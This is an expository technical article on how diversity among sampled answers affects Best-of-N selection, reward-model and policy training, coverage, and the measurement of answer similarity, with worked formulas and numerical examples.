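# Diversity among sampled candidates in Best-of-N selection and reward-model training

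## What are Best-of-N selection and reward-model training, and what is a diverse set of candidates?

Best-of-N selection is a way to get a better answer from a language model without retraining it. A program gives the model the same prompt N times and returns the answer that scores highest under a second model, the reward model, which developers have trained to imitate human or AI judgements of quality. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) credits the method to a 2020 paper on text summarisation by Stiennon and colleagues. The N answers to one prompt form a candidate set. Developers also use candidate sets to train both the reward model and the language model. All of these uses need answers that differ in some way, since N identical answers leave nothing to choose between, but it is less obvious how much they need to differ and in what respect.

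### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. The program then draws the next token at random, which is why the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much chance there is in the draw. If token i has logit $z_i$, its probability is

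$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with three possible continuations of "The dog chased": "cat", "ball" and "car", with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. They become 0.86, 0.12 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19 at a temperature of 2. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, so N runs give nearly identical answers.

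Raising the temperature is therefore the simplest way to make candidates differ. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a higher temperature explores more of the possible solutions but also produces more answers that are completely wrong. Temperature also acts on tokens rather than ideas, so an unlikely token may start a new line of argument or may just be a synonym.

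### Best-of-N as a procedure

Write x for the prompt, $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ for the model's distribution over answers (the literature on reinforcement learning calls the model a policy), and r(x, y) for the score that the reward model gives to answer y. Best-of-N is then

$$y_1, \ldots, y_N \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} = \underset{y \in \{y_1, \ldots, y_N\}}{\arg\max}\; r(x, y).$$

In the standard version, the model generates each answer independently, without using the others as input. Several methods for making candidates differ from one another give up this independence.

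Sessa and colleagues derived how Best-of-N changes the model's distribution of answers. If no two answers tie and F(y) is the share of the model's answers that score below y, Best-of-N returns y with $N \cdot F(y)^{N-1}$ times the probability that a single draw would. With N = 8, the very best answers come out almost eight times as often as before, and an answer of median score only a sixteenth as often. The procedure can't return anything the model would never write. It requires N times as much generation as a single answer, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that each additional answer helps less than the one before.

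A selector is anything that picks an answer from the set, and the reward model is one kind. Another is a vote, which returns the most common final answer. A third is an LLM judge, a language model instructed to compare answers. In code and mathematics, there may also be a verifier, such as a test suite or an answer key, that shows whether an answer is correct.

### Training a reward model on pairs

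People find it hard to give an answer a mark out of ten and easier to say which of two answers they prefer, so the usual training data consist of pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show one from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to various chatbots. The question was who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the answer with Ramaphosa. (The two answers differ in fact, in length and in caution, and the label doesn't record which of these decided the matter.)

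To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove its last layer, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They then need a rule that connects these numbers to the recorded preferences. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$,

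$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\Big].$$

If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher than the other and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so most of the correction comes from pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss, so answers that score 3 on different prompts may differ in quality. This does no harm in Best-of-N, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

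Developers still routinely use the loss. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, used it to train reward models on 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), pairs most often come from a candidate set. Developers sample several answers from one model, and a person, a reward model or an LLM judge marks preferred and dispreferred ones. Four answers give six possible pairs, but some developers keep only the pair made up of the best and worst answers.

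### Training the language model on its own candidates

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the language model so that its ordinary answers score higher. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

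KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) replaced the score r(x, y) in the Bradley-Terry loss with $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

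*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In each training step, the model samples a group of answers to each prompt, called a rollout group. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then uses the advantages to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and answers with below-average rewards less likely. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question.

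REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each answer with the mean of the other answers in the group and leaves out the division:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\mathrm{std}(r)}, \qquad A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \bar{r}_{-i}.$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the whole group, and $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the mean once answer i is left out.

If a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and gets two right (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0), GRPO gives the right answers an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, while RLOO gives them +0.86 and −0.29. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the change of baseline only multiplies the advantages by a constant, so the only real difference between the two formulas is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Under both methods, if every answer in a group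 earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

Candidate sets are thus used to pick an answer to return, to collect comparisons for a reward model, and to train the policy. The same kind of variety may not suit all three. For picking an answer, a set with one excellent answer and seven bad ones works well if the selector can find the excellent one. But an annotator learns little about fine distinctions from a pair in which one answer is nonsense. In a rollout group for policy training, the spread of rewards matters, regardless of what the answers look like.

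### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Coverage is the share of prompts for which at least one candidate is correct or acceptable. Papers on mathematics and code call it pass@N. If each answer to a problem is correct with probability $p$ and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ answers is correct is $1 - (1-p)^N$.

Selected-answer quality is how good the returned answer is. It depends on the selector as well as on the set, and Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, separate the two. Let k be the number of correct answers among the N, and $A_N(k)$ the chance that the selector then picks a correct one. The chance that Best-of-N returns a correct answer is

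$$S_N = \sum_{k=0}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k} A_N(k).$$

With p = 0.2 and N = 4, a perfect verifier returns a correct answer 59% of the time, which equals the coverage. A selector that picks at random is correct 20% of the time, no better than drawing a single sample. A real reward model usually falls between these, but it can fall below 20% if it scores some common type of wrong answer highly. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) measures this performance as recovery, which is the selector's gain over a single draw divided by the gain from perfect selection. A reward model that reached 35% in this example would have recovered 15 of 39 percentage points, or about 38%.

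Coverage can be much higher than the accuracy of the selected answers. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. As the number of samples per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the largest improvement from majority voting or reward models was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The models are old, and 41% doesn't indicate how current systems perform, but someone who saw only the coverage figures would have thought the benchmark was nearly solved.

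Trained-model behaviour is how the language model responds after training, when a user asks it once and no selector chooses among candidates. It can also change independently of coverage. In *DeepSeekMath*, training with GRPO raised the accuracy of a majority vote over K answers but left pass@K unchanged. The trained model gave correct answers more consistently, with no sign that it could find solutions it couldn't find before.

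Open-ended requests have no answer key, so coverage depends on the threshold someone chooses for an "acceptable" response. This is one reason so much of the evidence comes from mathematics and code.

### Four answers to one prompt

Answers can differ in wording, meaning or strategy. Suppose the model is asked for the smallest value of x² − 6x + 11 and gives four correct answers.

| | Answer | Compared with A |
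|---|---|---|
| A | Complete the square: x² − 6x + 11 = (x − 3)² + 2. A square is never negative, so the minimum is 2. | |
| B | This is two more than the square of x − 3. Since squares can't drop below zero, the lowest possible value is 2. | New wording, same meaning, same strategy |
| C | Complete the square: x² − 6x + 11 = (x − 3)² + 2. The minimum is 2, at x = 3. There is no maximum, because the square grows without limit. | Much shared wording, further claims, same strategy |
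| D | The derivative is 2x − 6, which is zero at x = 3. There the expression equals 9 − 18 + 11 = 2. | New wording, new steps, new strategy |

Lexical diversity is difference in words and phrases. B's wording differs a lot from A's, but the two are still near-duplicates because they hardly differ in content or quality. Semantic diversity is difference in meaning. Researchers usually measure it with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. C differs semantically from A because it makes claims that A doesn't.

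Only D adds approach-level diversity, a term from *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They count two correct solutions as different approaches if the solutions use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently, or take different viewpoints, such as coordinates versus classical geometry. A, B and C together cover one approach, while A and D cover two. Automatic measures can score a paraphrase as more different from the original solution than one that uses a new method.

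Lee and colleagues define the term only for mathematics problems with a definite answer, but it can be applied loosely to other prompts. For example, if someone asks for help with a noisy neighbour, four responses could all suggest talking to the neighbour, phrased differently, or they could suggest a conversation, a letter, a mediator and earplugs.

### Does diversity improve the result, or only coverage?

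One position is that diversity among candidates improves both the returned answer and the models that developers train on varied sets. Lee and colleagues have direct evidence for the claim about returned answers. Using three language models, they compared candidate sets of equal size that contained different numbers of approaches. The sets with more approaches had higher coverage and did better under voting and Best-of-N. The conditions were favourable, since a stronger model had written the plans for the solutions and each problem had at least three distinct plans that had led to a correct answer.

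The opposing position is that diversity improves only coverage. A more varied set is more likely to contain a good answer, but the selector still has to recognise it, and variety may also bring in more attractive wrong answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, argue that the bottleneck is recognising a right answer rather than producing one. As the number of samples grows, a vote becomes more likely to pick the model's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. Their argument is about taking more samples, not more varied ones, so it supports this position only indirectly. A more direct test would keep N fixed, vary how much the candidates differ, and measure both coverage and the quality of the returned answer.

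## Why would near-duplicate candidates waste compute?

The argument that near-duplicates waste compute usually starts from a count of repeated answers. *DeepPrune* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 solutions from each of four open reasoning models for each of more than 100 mathematics and science problems, then compared the final answers of all 120 pairs of solutions each model gave to a problem. For most of the models, more than 80% of the pairs agreed, and for GLM-4.5-Air 94.5% did. The paper concludes that repeats waste more than 80% of the compute.

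The count alone doesn't show that compute was wasted, because a model that solves a problem nine times out of ten will produce at least 81% agreeing pairs. The second experiment is better evidence. It used a judge, trained to predict from unfinished solutions which ones would reach the same answer, to stop the expected repeats early. Compared with a vote among 512 full solutions, this used 66% to 88.5% fewer tokens and kept the accuracy of the selected answer within 3.4 percentage points.

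When candidates are near-duplicates, fewer draws would have done nearly as well, at least for a vote. The stronger claim, that the same number of more varied draws would have done better, depends on which candidates the repeats displaced.

### The expected best of N

Suppose that the quality of an answer is a single number and that the selector reads it without error. Suppose also that the qualities of a model's answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the within-prompt spread. Each quality is then $\mu + \sigma Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is a standard normal variable. Scaling and shifting all the qualities together doesn't change which one is largest, so

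$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \le N} q_i\Big] = \mu + \sigma\, m_N, \qquad m_N = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \le N} Z_i\Big].$$

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves a version of this and adds that $m_N$ is at most $\sqrt{2 \log N}$, which it approaches as $N$ grows. For commonly used values of $N$, $m_4$ is about 1.03, $m_{16}$ about 1.77 and $m_{64}$ about 2.34.

The gain from selection is the product $\sigma m_N$, and offsetting a loss of spread takes many extra draws. If near-duplication halves the spread, 16 draws gain 0.88 of the original $\sigma$, which falls between the gains from 3 draws (0.85) and 4 draws (1.03) at full spread. Matching 4 full-spread draws takes about 32 half-spread ones. For large N, the square-root formula implies that N draws at half the spread gain roughly as much as $N^{1/4}$ draws at full spread.

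This is the best argument against near-duplicates, but it assumes the mean stays fixed, and methods that make answers more varied often make the average answer worse. A method that widens the spread by $\Delta\sigma$ and lowers the mean by $\delta$ helps only if $m_N \Delta\sigma > \delta$. Widening the spread by 0.3 points offsets a 0.31-point drop in the mean with 4 draws and a 0.70-point drop with 64. The same change of prompt or temperature could therefore hurt a developer who samples 4 answers and help one who samples 64.

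The argument also leans on the normal distribution. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives a formula that holds for any distribution of scores. If $Q(u)$ is the score that a share u of the answers fall at or below, the expected best of N is

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

The weight $N u^{N-1}$ is concentrated near u = 1. With 16 draws, 81% of it falls on the top tenth of the distribution, so variety among mediocre and bad answers hardly matters.

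Two prompts can have answers with the same mean score, 0, and the same standard deviation, 1, but benefit very differently from Best-of-N selection. Suppose a tenth of the answers to the first prompt score 3 and the rest score −1/3, while a tenth of the answers to the second score −3 and the rest score 1/3. The expected best of 16 is 2.38 for the first prompt and 0.33 for the second, whereas the formula for normally distributed scores would give 1.77 for both. A higher temperature that mostly adds very bad answers would therefore raise the measured standard deviation without improving the selected answer.

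Some common measures of success don't depend on how much the candidates differ. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that the answer returned by Best-of-N beats a fresh single draw at most N/(N+1) of the time, counting ties as half. This is because each of N + 1 independent draws is equally likely to be the best, and the selector has N of them. With 16 draws the limit is 94%, and without ties Best-of-N reaches it however small the differences between answers. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* converts every reward into its rank among the model's answers to the same prompt. This lets one stopping rule work for many tasks, but it also makes a prompt with sixteen near-duplicates look as worthwhile to sample as one with sixteen very different answers.

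### Counting distinct ideas

Quality scores are hard to come by for open-ended requests, and it is often easier to count ideas. Suppose each answer expresses exactly one idea and idea j has probability $q_j$. The chance that N draws miss it is $(1-q_j)^N$, so the expected number of distinct ideas is

$$\sum_j \big[1 - (1-q_j)^N\big].$$

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) uses the same sum to count distinct security findings from repeated checks, weighting each item by its importance.

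If one idea has probability 0.9 and ten others have probability 0.01 each, sixteen draws yield about 2.5 distinct ideas. If all eleven were equally likely, sixteen draws would yield about 8.6. Reaching that number with the original probabilities would take about 142 draws. This example is more extreme than what researchers have measured on open-ended topics. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that fitted a recurring idea.

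A standard summary of this concentration is the effective number of answers, $1/\sum_j q_j^2$. The sum is the probability that two independent draws give the same idea. In the example, this probability is 0.811, so the effective number is 1.2, compared with 11 when all the ideas are equally likely.

Missing an idea matters only if it is better than the most common one. If each of the eleven ideas is equally likely to be the best, the concentrated sampler includes the best one 23% of the time and the even sampler 78% of the time. But the idea a well-trained model produces most often is presumably more likely than the others to be the best. If it is the best with probability 0.9, the concentrated sampler includes the best idea 91% of the time and the even sampler still 78%. The two samplers are equally likely to include the best idea when that probability is about 0.74.

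Flattening the distribution therefore relies on the model's most probable idea being wrong. Avoiding repeats doesn't rely on this, because a program that produced each of the eleven ideas once would always include the best one, with 11 draws instead of 16. It is also harder to do, since the program has to recognise when two answers express the same idea.

### Independent draws are not correlated

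In standard Best-of-N, a model's answers to one prompt are drawn independently, though people often explain duplication by saying the answers are correlated. Seeing the first answer doesn't change the probabilities of the second for anyone who knows the model's distribution. If each draw succeeds with probability $p$, coverage is therefore exactly $1-(1-p)^N$, however alike the answers look.

A model that always writes either the same correct solution or the same wrong one can be right as often as a model that never repeats a sentence. If both are right 20% of the time, ten draws from either contain a correct solution 89% of the time. The first model repeats itself because each draw comes from a concentrated distribution, which would be just as concentrated if the model answered only once.

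There are thus only two ways for diversity to raise coverage. It can change the distribution of the individual draws, and so p, or it can make the draws depend on one another. Helcig and Jaggi (2026), in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, write this as an identity. Let P be the joint distribution of a set of K answers, $P_k$ the distribution of the k-th answer taken alone, and $\pi$ the model's ordinary distribution. Then

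$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P \,\|\, \pi^{\otimes K}\big) = \sum_{k} \mathrm{KL}(P_k \,\|\, \pi) + \mathrm{KL}\Big(P \,\Big\|\, \bigotimes_k P_k\Big),$$

where $\pi^{\otimes K}$ stands for K independent draws. The sum measures how far the individual draws have changed, and the last term measures their dependence. Raising the temperature affects only the sum. A sampler in which each answer steers away from the others can affect both.

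Helcig and Jaggi also prove that if the individual distributions stay fixed, making the draws depend on one another raises coverage by at most $(1-1/K)^K$, or 34.9 percentage points for ten draws. Suppose each draw is correct with probability p, and no two of the K draws succeed together unless they have to. Coverage is then Kp, up to a maximum of 1. With p = 0.1 and K = 10, it is 100%, compared with 65.1% for independent draws, which is a difference of 34.9 points.

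That is the most favourable case, and the gain is much smaller on hard problems. With p = 0.01, ten perfectly spread draws include a correct answer 10% of the time, and ten independent draws do so 9.6% of the time. When correct answers are rare, two of them seldom appear in the same small set, so spreading the draws removes almost no duplicate successes, and any large improvement has to come from a higher p.

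### Mixing prompt styles

A developer can raise the average p without finding a better prompt if different prompts fail on different problems. Suppose that, for some problem, prompts in style A lead to a correct answer with probability 0.2 and prompts in style B never do, but the developer doesn't know which style works.

| How the developer makes ten draws | Coverage |
|---|---|
| All from one style, chosen by a coin toss | 45% |
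| A new coin toss before each draw | 65% |
| Five from each style | 67% |
| All from A, if the developer knew | 89% |

In the first three schemes, the average draw succeeds 10% of the time, but the successes are distributed differently. Committing to one style gives either a set with two correct answers on average or a set with none, and the second correct answer adds nothing to coverage. Mixing styles moves some of these extra correct answers to sets that would otherwise have none.

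For k styles with success probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_k$, the chances of total failure always come in the same order:

$$\prod_j (1-p_j)^{N/k} \;\le\; \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_j (1-p_j)\Big)^{N} \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_j (1-p_j)^N.$$

The left-hand case takes an equal number of draws from each style, the middle case picks a random style for each draw, and the right-hand case picks one random style for the whole set. All three give the same result if the styles work equally well on the problem, so mixing doesn't help then. If the developer already knows which style is better, mixing does much worse than using that style alone (67% against 89% in the example).

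Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a general theorem on this effect in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*. In their notation, $r$ is a question with its instructions, $\eta$ is the ordinary randomness of sampling, $\xi$ is an added source of variety such as a change of prompt, and $q(r, \eta, \xi)$ is the log probability that an attempt fails. Their baseline uses a reference setting $\xi^0$ for all N attempts, while the diversified policy draws a new $\xi$ for each attempt.

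Hypothesis 3.1, on dispersion, requires the added variety to make a difference. For every question that at least one setting can solve,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\, \big| q(r,\eta,\xi) - \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\, q(r,\eta,\xi) \big| \ge \hat\mu_1 > 0.$$

Hypothesis 3.3, on fidelity, requires that no setting be much worse than the reference when used for all N attempts and averaged over questions. For some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 and any setting $\xi^*$,

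$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_r\, \mathbb{E}_\eta \big[e^{N q(r,\eta,\xi^*)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_r\, \mathbb{E}_\eta \big[e^{N q(r,\eta,\xi^0)}\big]} \le 1 + \epsilon.$$

Theorem 3.5 then states that there is a positive sequence $C_N$, which increases with N at least in proportion to $\hat\mu_1^2 N/(1+\epsilon)$, such that

$$P^N_{\text{div}} \le \frac{P^N_{\text{reg}} - P^{\infty}_{\text{reg}}}{1 + C_N} + P^{\infty}_{\text{div}}, \qquad P^{\infty}_{\text{div}} \le P^{\infty}_{\text{reg}}.$$

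Here $P^N$ is the probability that all N attempts fail, for the diversified policy (div) and the baseline (reg). Its limit, $P^\infty$, is the share of questions that the policy never solves. Wang and colleagues present this as a result about Best-of-N, but it bounds coverage.

As printed, the inequality is too strong. Suppose style A solves half of a benchmark's questions with probability 0.2 per attempt and never solves the other half, while style B does the reverse. Both hypotheses hold, with $\epsilon = 0$. After ten attempts, the baseline, which uses only A, has failed on 55% of the questions, including the 50% it can never solve. The mixed policy can eventually solve every question, so the theorem implies that its failure rate after ten attempts is at most about 5%, but the actual rate is 35%.

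The error is at the end of the proof, which subtracts $P^{\infty}_{\text{reg}}$ in the numerator where the preceding steps justify only $P^{\infty}_{\text{div}}$. Correcting it removes the contradiction, and the conclusion that diversity lowers the floor still holds. The paper's other conclusion, that diversity speeds up convergence, does not hold in general. In this example, the baseline approaches its floor of 50% at the rate $0.8^N$, while the mixed policy approaches zero at the slower rate $0.9^N$.

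The two hypotheses still describe useful variety well. Merely rewording the prompt leaves the chance of failure unchanged, so $\hat\mu_1$ is close to zero. Adding irrelevant text may change that chance a lot, but it makes $\epsilon$ large. Because fidelity has to hold for every N, each setting must leave about as many questions unsolvable as the reference does. Ideally, the prompts would be equally good on average but fail on different questions. Wang and colleagues report higher coverage from several kinds of prompt that roughly fit this description.

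### Effective samples and effective answers

If draws for one prompt are independent, it may seem odd that several papers measure large correlations between them. The explanation lies in what they average over. Bay and Yearick borrow a correction from survey research, where ten people from one household are less informative than ten strangers. Let s be the average accuracy on a benchmark and $\rho$ the correlation between the correctness of two attempts at the same problem. The share of correct answers among n attempts has variance

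$$\frac{s(1-s)}{n}\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big].$$

The bracket is called the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective number of samples,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

which can never exceed $1/\rho$.

Bay and Yearick estimate two values of $\rho$ that differ by a factor of several hundred. For the correlation within a problem, they used five separate sessions in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct made 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. Each problem's success rate varied between sessions barely more than chance would explain, which gave a $\rho$ of about 0.0007. This is expected, because the attempts share only a prompt and a fixed model.

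Using the logs of Brown and colleagues, they found correlations between problems of 0.41 to 0.61, which arise because some problems are harder than others. If Llama-3-70B-Instruct gets one attempt at a randomly chosen MATH problem right, the problem is probably easy, and the chance that the next attempt is right rises from 48% to about 80%. Once the problem is known, the first result doesn't change the chance that the next attempt is right.

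With $\rho$ around 0.5, ten thousand attempts at one problem are worth about two independent observations for estimating the model's average accuracy on the benchmark, and testing more problems would improve that estimate. Ten thousand attempts can still solve problems that two would miss. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, where s is 0.27 and the ceiling on $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 2.1, the coverage formula gives 48%, but Brown and colleagues measured 98%.

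*UpSkill* (2026) is an example of the confusion. It defines coverage for independent draws from one prompt, then suggests discounting the number of attempts by the same factor, with $\rho$ as the correlation between successes. But $\rho$ is zero for such draws, so there is nothing to discount. The paper calls the adjustment crude but still concludes that reducing dependence matters as much as raising accuracy, which doesn't follow.

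Even where the correlation is real, it doesn't determine coverage. If a developer tosses a coin to pick one of the two prompt styles for all the draws, the draws are correlated because they all depend on the same toss. Here $\rho$ is 1/9, and ten draws have an effective number of 5. The coverage formula gives 41%, close to the true 45%. With unlimited draws, the effective number rises to 9 and the formula gives 61%. The true limit is 50%, because half the time the developer picks the style that never works.

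*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* constructs pairs of models to prove that two models can have the same average success rate and the same correlation between attempts but reach different coverage. In its numerical example, the average and the correlation are both 0.1. As attempts increase, coverage climbs to 100% in one model because every task has some chance of success, but stops at 53% in the other because the remaining tasks have none.

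Coverage curves also flatten when problems differ in difficulty, which is easy to mistake for duplication. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives a minimal case in which a model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. Two attempts cover 50%, but the formula with the average p of 0.5 predicts 75%. In less extreme cases the curve keeps rising, but slowly. Bay and Yearick show that if success rates across problems follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the uncovered share eventually shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, each halving of that share takes about ten times as many draws. These draws are independent given the problem and could all be worded differently, so a flattening curve on a benchmark is no evidence that the model is repeating itself.

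A lower correlation across questions can still be a sign of useful variety. In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state that solutions sampled from one prompt are independent and that their correlation arises across questions. When they replaced a single prompt with varied templates, this correlation fell in 55 of 60 combinations of model and benchmark, by 16% on average. Such a drop would occur if different templates succeeded on different questions. The effect is modest, though. A 16% drop would lower a correlation of 0.5 to 0.42, raising the maximum effective number of samples from 2 to 2.4.

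Concentration is a separate quantity, and the effective number of answers is the measure to use. In the log with 256 attempts per problem, Bay and Yearick found a median of about 13 effective answers.

| | Effective number of samples | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ | $1/\sum_a p_a^2$ |
| Data it needs | Which attempts were correct, on many problems | How often each answer came up, on one problem |
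| Value found by Bay and Yearick | About 2 for 10,000 attempts | About 13 for 256 attempts |
| What it governs | How precisely the attempts measure average accuracy | How soon a vote settles on an answer |

Neither number limits coverage. The effective number of answers is about 1 for a model that gives the right answer 99% of the time and about 100 for a model that scatters its guesses over a hundred wrong answers. A low number is a problem only when the most common answer is wrong. Bay and Yearick counted final answers, so two solutions that reach the same result by different methods count as one.

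### How far selection can move the model

Concentration also affects how much Best-of-N can change what a user sees. Researchers measure this change as the KL divergence between the answers Best-of-N returns and the model's ordinary answers, which for years they calculated as $\log N - (N-1)/N$. The formula follows from Sessa and colleagues' result that Best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer by $N F^{N-1}$, where $F$ is the share of answers that score lower. The average logarithm of that factor is $\log N$ plus $(N-1)$ times the average of $\log F$, and the average of $\log F$ is $-1/N$ for the best of $N$ draws. With 16 draws, the formula gives 1.84.

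Beirami and colleagues prove that this value is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that every answer has negligible probability, so that no answer is drawn twice. If a model has just two possible answers, each with probability 1/2, Best-of-N can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, however large N is. In general, the divergence can't exceed $\log(1/p)$, where p is the probability of the model's best answer, so the formula is loose when N times p is large. When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 9B "What is the capital of France?" and used the model's own likelihood as the reward, the formula was already well above the true divergence at about 20 draws.

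They also show that the error is at most $2N(N-1)$ divided by the effective number of answers, so the formula is accurate if that number is much larger than $N^2$. For 16 draws, an effective number of 4,800 guarantees an error of at most 0.1.

Long answers pass that test easily, because a model almost never writes the same two paragraphs twice. But "answer" here means an exact string of text, so near-duplicates count as different answers. The divergence splits into a part for the choice of idea and a part for the choice of wording within an idea. In the earlier example, the model expresses one idea 90% of the time. If that idea is the best and the reward model scores its many wordings slightly differently, best of 16 returns the idea practically every time, with a total divergence of 1.84. Moving the idea from 90% to 100% accounts for 0.11 of that total. The remaining 1.73 comes from choosing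 among paraphrases, which helps the user only to the extent that the reward model's scores for wording are sound.

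## How alike are the answers that one model gives, and how is this measured?

To count the ideas in a set of answers, researchers need a rule for deciding when two answers express the same idea. People can judge a few dozen pairs, but studies of repetition compare thousands of answers, so researchers use automatic measures. The same set of answers can look varied under one measure and repetitive under another.

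### Distances between answers

N-gram distance compares the short word sequences in two answers. If $G_n(y)$ is the collection of n-word sequences in answer y, repeats included, the distance between answers A and B is

$$d_n(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|G_n(A) \cap G_n(B)|}{|G_n(A) \cup G_n(B)|}.$$

The distance is 0 if the answers contain the same sequences and 1 if they share none. In the earlier example about the smallest value of x² − 6x + 11, answer B paraphrased answer A, C added claims to A's text, and D used a different method. With n = 2, and ignoring capitals, colons, commas and full stops, the distance from A is 0.58 for C and 0.95 for both B and D, so the paraphrase and the new method get the same score.

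BLEU, a score first used for machine translation, measures what share of a text's word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each answer this way, using all the other answers as the references, and averages the scores. Diversity is then one minus that average.

Cosine distance is the usual measure of semantic diversity. It depends on the angle between the two answers' embeddings, $E(A)$ and $E(B)$:

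$$d_{\cos}(A,B) = 1 - \frac{E(A)\cdot E(B)}{\|E(A)\|\,\|E(B)\|}.$$

Many papers report only the fraction, called cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical answers.

Researchers usually measure the diversity of a set of answers by averaging the distance between all pairs. However, a set with one dominant idea and a few very different ones can have the same average as a set of mild variations. The Vendi score estimates how many dissimilar answers a set contains. It is $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise similarities divided by the number of answers. For sixteen answers, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 16 if they have no similarity to one another.

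### Sorting answers into groups

Other methods sort the answers into groups and count the groups. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a classifier trained to detect whether two answers are equivalent. They go through the answers in order and add each one to a list unless the classifier matches it with an answer already there. The length of the list is the number of distinct answers.

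The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of pairs in one test and 88% in another. Its mistakes can add up, because the program compares each new answer with every answer on the list. If the classifier wrongly matched 5% of differing pairs, and these errors were independent, a new answer that differed from all 20 answers on a list would have a 64% chance of being dropped.

Clustering algorithms can also group the embeddings, but the number of groups depends heavily on the algorithm. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* applied three algorithms to metaphors on twelve topics. One found 22 to 41 groups per topic, another found 6 to 17, and the third found 4 to 23.

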